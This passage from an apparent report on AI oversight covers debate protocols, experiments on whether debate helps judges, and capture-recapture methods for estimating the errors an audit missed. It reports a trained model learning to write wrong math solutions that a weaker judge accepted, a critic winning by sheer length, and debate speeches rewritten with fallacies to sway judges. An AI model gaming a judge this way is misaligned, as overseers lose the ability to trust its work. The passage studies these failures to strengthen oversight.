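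The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question separately and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method limited to asking the judge for verdicts can use substantially fewer judgments on the same set of subclaims. They still assume that an honest prover can find a split below the sensitivity limit and answer every subclaim, that both sides accept the rule for combining the answers, and that the person's final verdicts are correct. If the prover loses at the last stage, the overseer learns that a specific subclaim is false, which is a form of error localization, but if it loses because its split was too sensitive, the overseer doesn't learn where the error is.

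### Whether debate helps judges

Experiments have used much simpler debates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them student debaters, argued and judged hard questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations. For comparison, the judge sometimes talked to a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

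| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 on both sides | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, debate was more accurate and the sessions were about a third shorter. Judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. With GPT-4, debate made no significant difference, partly because the model was bad at choosing evidence and defending wrong answers.

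The judges in that study lacked the text, so some of the benefit may have come from the quotations. An overseer auditing an argument usually has the full text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this situation by having a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with each answer fully visible. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its false-alarm rate. The critic did not help in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also did less checking of its own. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% when it judged alone, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic was present.

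A single critique, like those that judge models write, gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate and led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. An overseer who only wants a verdict can therefore skip the rebuttals.

Results for human judges are more encouraging than those for models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But judges chose between two statements, so 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

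Debate may be more valuable in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy took longer to reach its high of 74.7% but stayed near it. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%.

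None of these experiments measured whether judges could find where the reasoning failed. The judges only decided which answer was right or whether an answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues' judge was supposed to accept any solution with the right final answer, even one with a false step. It is therefore untested whether debate helps an overseer find the bad step in a long argument.

### Mistaken judges and shared blind spots

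Debate helps only if the judge reaches the right verdict. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, so the average effect of such tricks may be smaller. But a debater trained to win would also learn to keep the tricks that work.

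In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. A jury is another possible remedy. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%, but no kind of jury significantly helped model judges. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

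Defenders of debate can also reply that a judge should make fewer mistakes when deciding one small step than when deciding a whole case. This is plausible, but the judges in all of these experiments were asked about the whole answer.

The two debaters may also miss the same error. In the studies by Elasky, Carro, Kenton and their colleagues, a single model argued both sides, and two copies of a model are likely to share many blind spots. If both accept a bad step, bisection has no dispute about it to narrow. Rewarding the opponent for finding faults gives it a reason to look harder, but looking harder won't reveal an error it is unable to recognize. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and an overseer could run the same test on critics from different developers. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids part of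 the problem because the opponent picks subclaims at random and may pick a false one that neither debater doubts, though the person judging that subclaim must still recognize that it is false.

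## Estimating how many errors an audit has missed

Two debaters who share a blind spot will both accept the same bad step, and the overseer won't hear about it. Other audits also miss errors, and their lists of confirmed errors don't show how many. The overseer can estimate the number of missed errors by planting known errors and measuring what share the auditor catches, by comparing the lists of two auditors who worked separately, or by having an expert check a random sample of steps.

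### Planting known errors

The idea comes from software testing. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace it to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting faults in a program before testing it. If testers find planted and real faults at the same rate, then:

real errors in total = real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

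Suppose an overseer plants 10 errors in a long report. The auditor catches 8 of them and also finds 12 real errors. The catch rate is 80%, so the report had about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real errors, and about 3 remain. But 10 planted errors are a small sample. Catching 8 of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, which puts the total number of real errors between 12 and 27.

The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, but Musa and others objected in the 1980s that planted errors are much easier to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this with 12 language models that reviewed circuit designs written as code. For each of 42 designs, the models judged one version with a bug that an AI had written by accident and one with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. They missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted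 ones (1.8%), so a test with planted bugs would have put the miss rate at about a third of its true value. Both rates are low partly because the models tended to reject designs, including about a fifth of the correct ones. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to find because they change one visible symbol, while accidental ones sit in code that a model generated to look right.

Other comparisons had similar results. In the PARC experiments described earlier, GPT-4o did much better on planted errors than on natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every AI review system tested did worse on real mistakes in scientific papers than on contradictions a model wrote into them.

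Planted errors can look natural but occur in different proportions from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of a model's faulty programs for students' work. But 68% of the model's errors were faults in conditions or boundary values, while 28% of the students' programs had logical errors that fitted none of the named categories. These proportions matter because auditors catch some types of error much more often than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted several types of error in real papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 80% of one type and 22% of another. If an auditor with those catch rates had found 12 real errors, an overseer who had planted only the easier type would estimate that it had missed 3, and one who had planted only the harder type would estimate about 42.

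If earlier drafts of the argument contained mistakes that someone corrected, the overseer can put those back, which is a better way to plant errors. They are real mistakes, but only ones that somebody was able to find.

Three precautions make the test more reliable:

- Confirm that each planted error is an error. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" designs turned out to work correctly, and they accounted for half of the apparent misses.
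- Count an error as caught only if the auditor describes it. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.
- Don't tell the auditor how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), giving GPT-5.4 the number raised its score for reporting the right count from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for matching the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

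### Comparing two auditors

The second method needs no planted errors. George Pólya described it in a 1976 note, *Probabilities in Proofreading*. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Chandra Sekar and Deming had published the same estimate in 1949, for counting births and deaths.

Suppose a text contains N errors. One auditor finds each error with probability p and the other with probability q, and they work independently. Futility Closet (2015) gives Pólya's reasoning. The first auditor finds about a = pN errors, the second finds about b = qN, and about c = pqN appear on both lists. Then

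ab / c = (pN × qN) / (pqN) = N

The unknown probabilities cancel, so the overseer doesn't need to know how good either auditor is. Together they have found a + b − c different errors, and subtracting this from N leaves

errors nobody found = (a − c)(b − c) / c

Say one auditor finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists.

| | Second auditor found | Second auditor missed |
|---|---|---|
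| First auditor found | 6 | 6 |
| First auditor missed | 4 | 6 × 4 ÷ 6 = 4 |

The estimate is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 errors in total, of which the auditors found 16 and missed 4. Treating the second auditor's list as a set of planted errors gives the same result. The first auditor caught 6 of those 10, or 60%, so the 12 errors on the first list should be about 60% of the total.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, supplies a formal model of the argument and estimates how well the formula performs. In practice it is fragile when few errors appear on both lists, and undefined when none do. A variant due to Chapman, which El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend for two inspectors, always gives an answer:

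N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

Here it gives 19.4. The two reviewers of the aircraft safety case described earlier found 12 and 4 distinct faults, with only one in common. Pólya's formula gives a total of 48 faults for that case, and Chapman's gives about 32. One more shared fault would have halved Pólya's estimate to 24.

The overseer also has to match the lists carefully. In the proof about primes, one auditor might flag Step 5 and another Step 7, which fails only because Step 5 does. Counting these as two errors lowers c and raises the estimate. In the example, failing to match one of the six shared errors would raise the estimate from 20 to 24. The overseer also has to remove false flags from both lists before matching them.

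### Shared blind spots

The formula underestimates the total when the auditors tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the text in the example contained ten more errors of a kind that neither auditor can recognize. Neither auditor's list would change, so the estimate would still be 20, but the text would have 30 errors, 14 of them undetected. Language models are especially prone to this problem because repeated readings by one model often all miss the same error.

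The estimate can be too low even if the auditors have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to find than others. For example, a text might have 20 easy errors, which each auditor finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each auditor | 18 | 2 | 20 |
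| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4, or about 24 errors. The auditors have found nearly 24 between them, so the overseer would conclude that almost no errors remain, when in fact 16 do. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* calculates a similar effect for repeated readings. After four readings, the assumption that all errors are equally easy to find understated the number left by a factor of at least 2.5, and by a factor of 22 in one plausible case.

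Auditors who specialize cause the opposite problem. If one checks algebra and the other checks citations, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. This could easily happen when people and models audit the same text. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. Even when three AI models used the same review tool, all three flagged only 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. Little overlap may mean that many errors remain or that the reviewers were looking for different things, and the formula gives the same estimate in both cases.

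Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if a find by one auditor never makes a find by the other less likely, the number of missed errors is at least (a − c)(b − c) / c. Under that condition, the 4 in the example is a minimum, and overlap alone can't give a maximum. They also prove that if the auditors are interchangeable, the next one will on average find at most as many new errors as the number that only one auditor found, divided by the number of auditors so far. In the example, 10 errors appear on only one list, so a third auditor would find at most 5 new errors on average.

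### Results from software inspection

Briand and colleagues tested these estimates on documents whose errors they knew. In two experiments in 1994 and 1995, software professionals at a NASA centre each read requirements documents alone and listed the faults. The eight documents, counting revised versions separately, each had 15 to 29 known faults and six to eight readers. The faults were real ones found during development. The researchers then formed every possible team of two or more readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number of faults.

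For teams of two, the median estimate from Pólya's formula was 45% too low, so 29 faults would be estimated as 16. The formula gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs. With three readers, the estimate from the equivalent formula was still 34% too low.

Larger teams did better with a method called the jackknife, which allows for faults of unequal difficulty. It uses the faults that only one reader found, on the principle that many such faults suggest many that nobody found. In its simplest form:

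N = faults found + (k − 1)/k × faults found by exactly one reader

where k is the number of readers. If four readers find 16 faults and 8 of those are on only one list, the estimate is 16 + ¾ × 8 = 22. In an earlier report on the same data, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, put the median error of such models at 5% to 16% with four or more readers. They advise against using any of these estimates with fewer than four.

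Scaling up the estimates to correct for the usual shortfall did not fix the smaller teams' estimates. For pairs, it roughly tripled the variance of Pólya's estimate, and it raised some estimates too high when they had been about right.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors checking documents with 30 faults to see why pairs do badly. When all the faults were easy and the inspectors had moderate ability, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was 3% too low. When two-thirds of the faults were hard, it was 60% too low. A document needed another inspection if the inspectors had found less than 57% of its faults. Decisions based on the estimate were right 83% of the time in the first case but only 20% in the second.

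Results on naturally occurring faults are mixed. Walia and Carver's *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (2008) studied requirements documents from a student project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues' review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found mostly evaluations and called for experience from practical use. Nobody seems to have tested the two-auditor estimate on machine-written proofs with a known number of errors.

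The pace of corrections can also help estimate how many errors an audit has missed. *PROBE* (2026) collected 2,457 known bugs in 20 software projects and modelled how quickly developers fix such bugs. It estimates that developers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years, so the known bugs are about a quarter to a third of that total. An overseer could apply this approach to the corrections to OpenAI's October manuscripts, but only if people keep reading them.

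### Random spot checks

Planted errors and overlapping lists both tell the overseer about errors that the auditors are able to find. A random spot check can reveal the others, provided that someone more reliable does the checking. If k of an argument's n steps are bad, the chance that a random sample of m steps contains none of them is

C(n − k, m) / C(n, m), or roughly (1 − m/n)ᵏ

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps from n. The sample has a 95% chance of including at least one bad step when this falls to 5%. For an argument of 200 steps, that requires the following samples:

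| Bad steps | Steps to check | Share of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 14% |
| 10 | 51 | 26% |
| 5 | 90 | 45% |
| 2 | 155 | 78% |
| 1 | 190 | 95% |

These figures assume that the checker recognizes every bad step it reads. If it recognizes only 80% of them, the sample needed when there are ten bad steps rises from 51 to about 65. When there is only one bad step, no sample gives a 95% chance of catching it.

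If an argument has one bad step, the chance of finding it equals the share of steps checked. Reading 20 steps of a 200-step proof would miss a lone fatal error nine times out of ten. Even if an expert checks 60 random steps of that proof and finds nothing wrong, the overseer can be 95% confident only that it has no more than 8 bad steps, any one of which could be fatal. Sampling works better for a report with many separate findings, because a few bad steps may spoil only a few findings.

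Spot checks are most informative after an audit, when the overseer samples only from the steps that nobody flagged. Chang and Zhang give the example of a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers pick out 200 of 1,000 submissions and human experts accept 120 of those. If a paper found by one reviewer is more likely to be found by the others, the overlap between the reviewers implies that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers. Without that assumption, the experts would have to read a sample of 192 of the 800 submissions that no reviewer picked to estimate the number missed to within 50 papers. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of AI reviewers.

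The same procedure works on an argument. Suppose an audit flags 12 of 200 steps, and an expert then checks 50 of the other 188 and finds one bad step. The best estimate is that the audit missed about 4 bad steps (188 ÷ 50), but the true number could be from 1 to about 18. If the audit had missed only one, there would have been a 73% chance that the expert's sample didn't include it.
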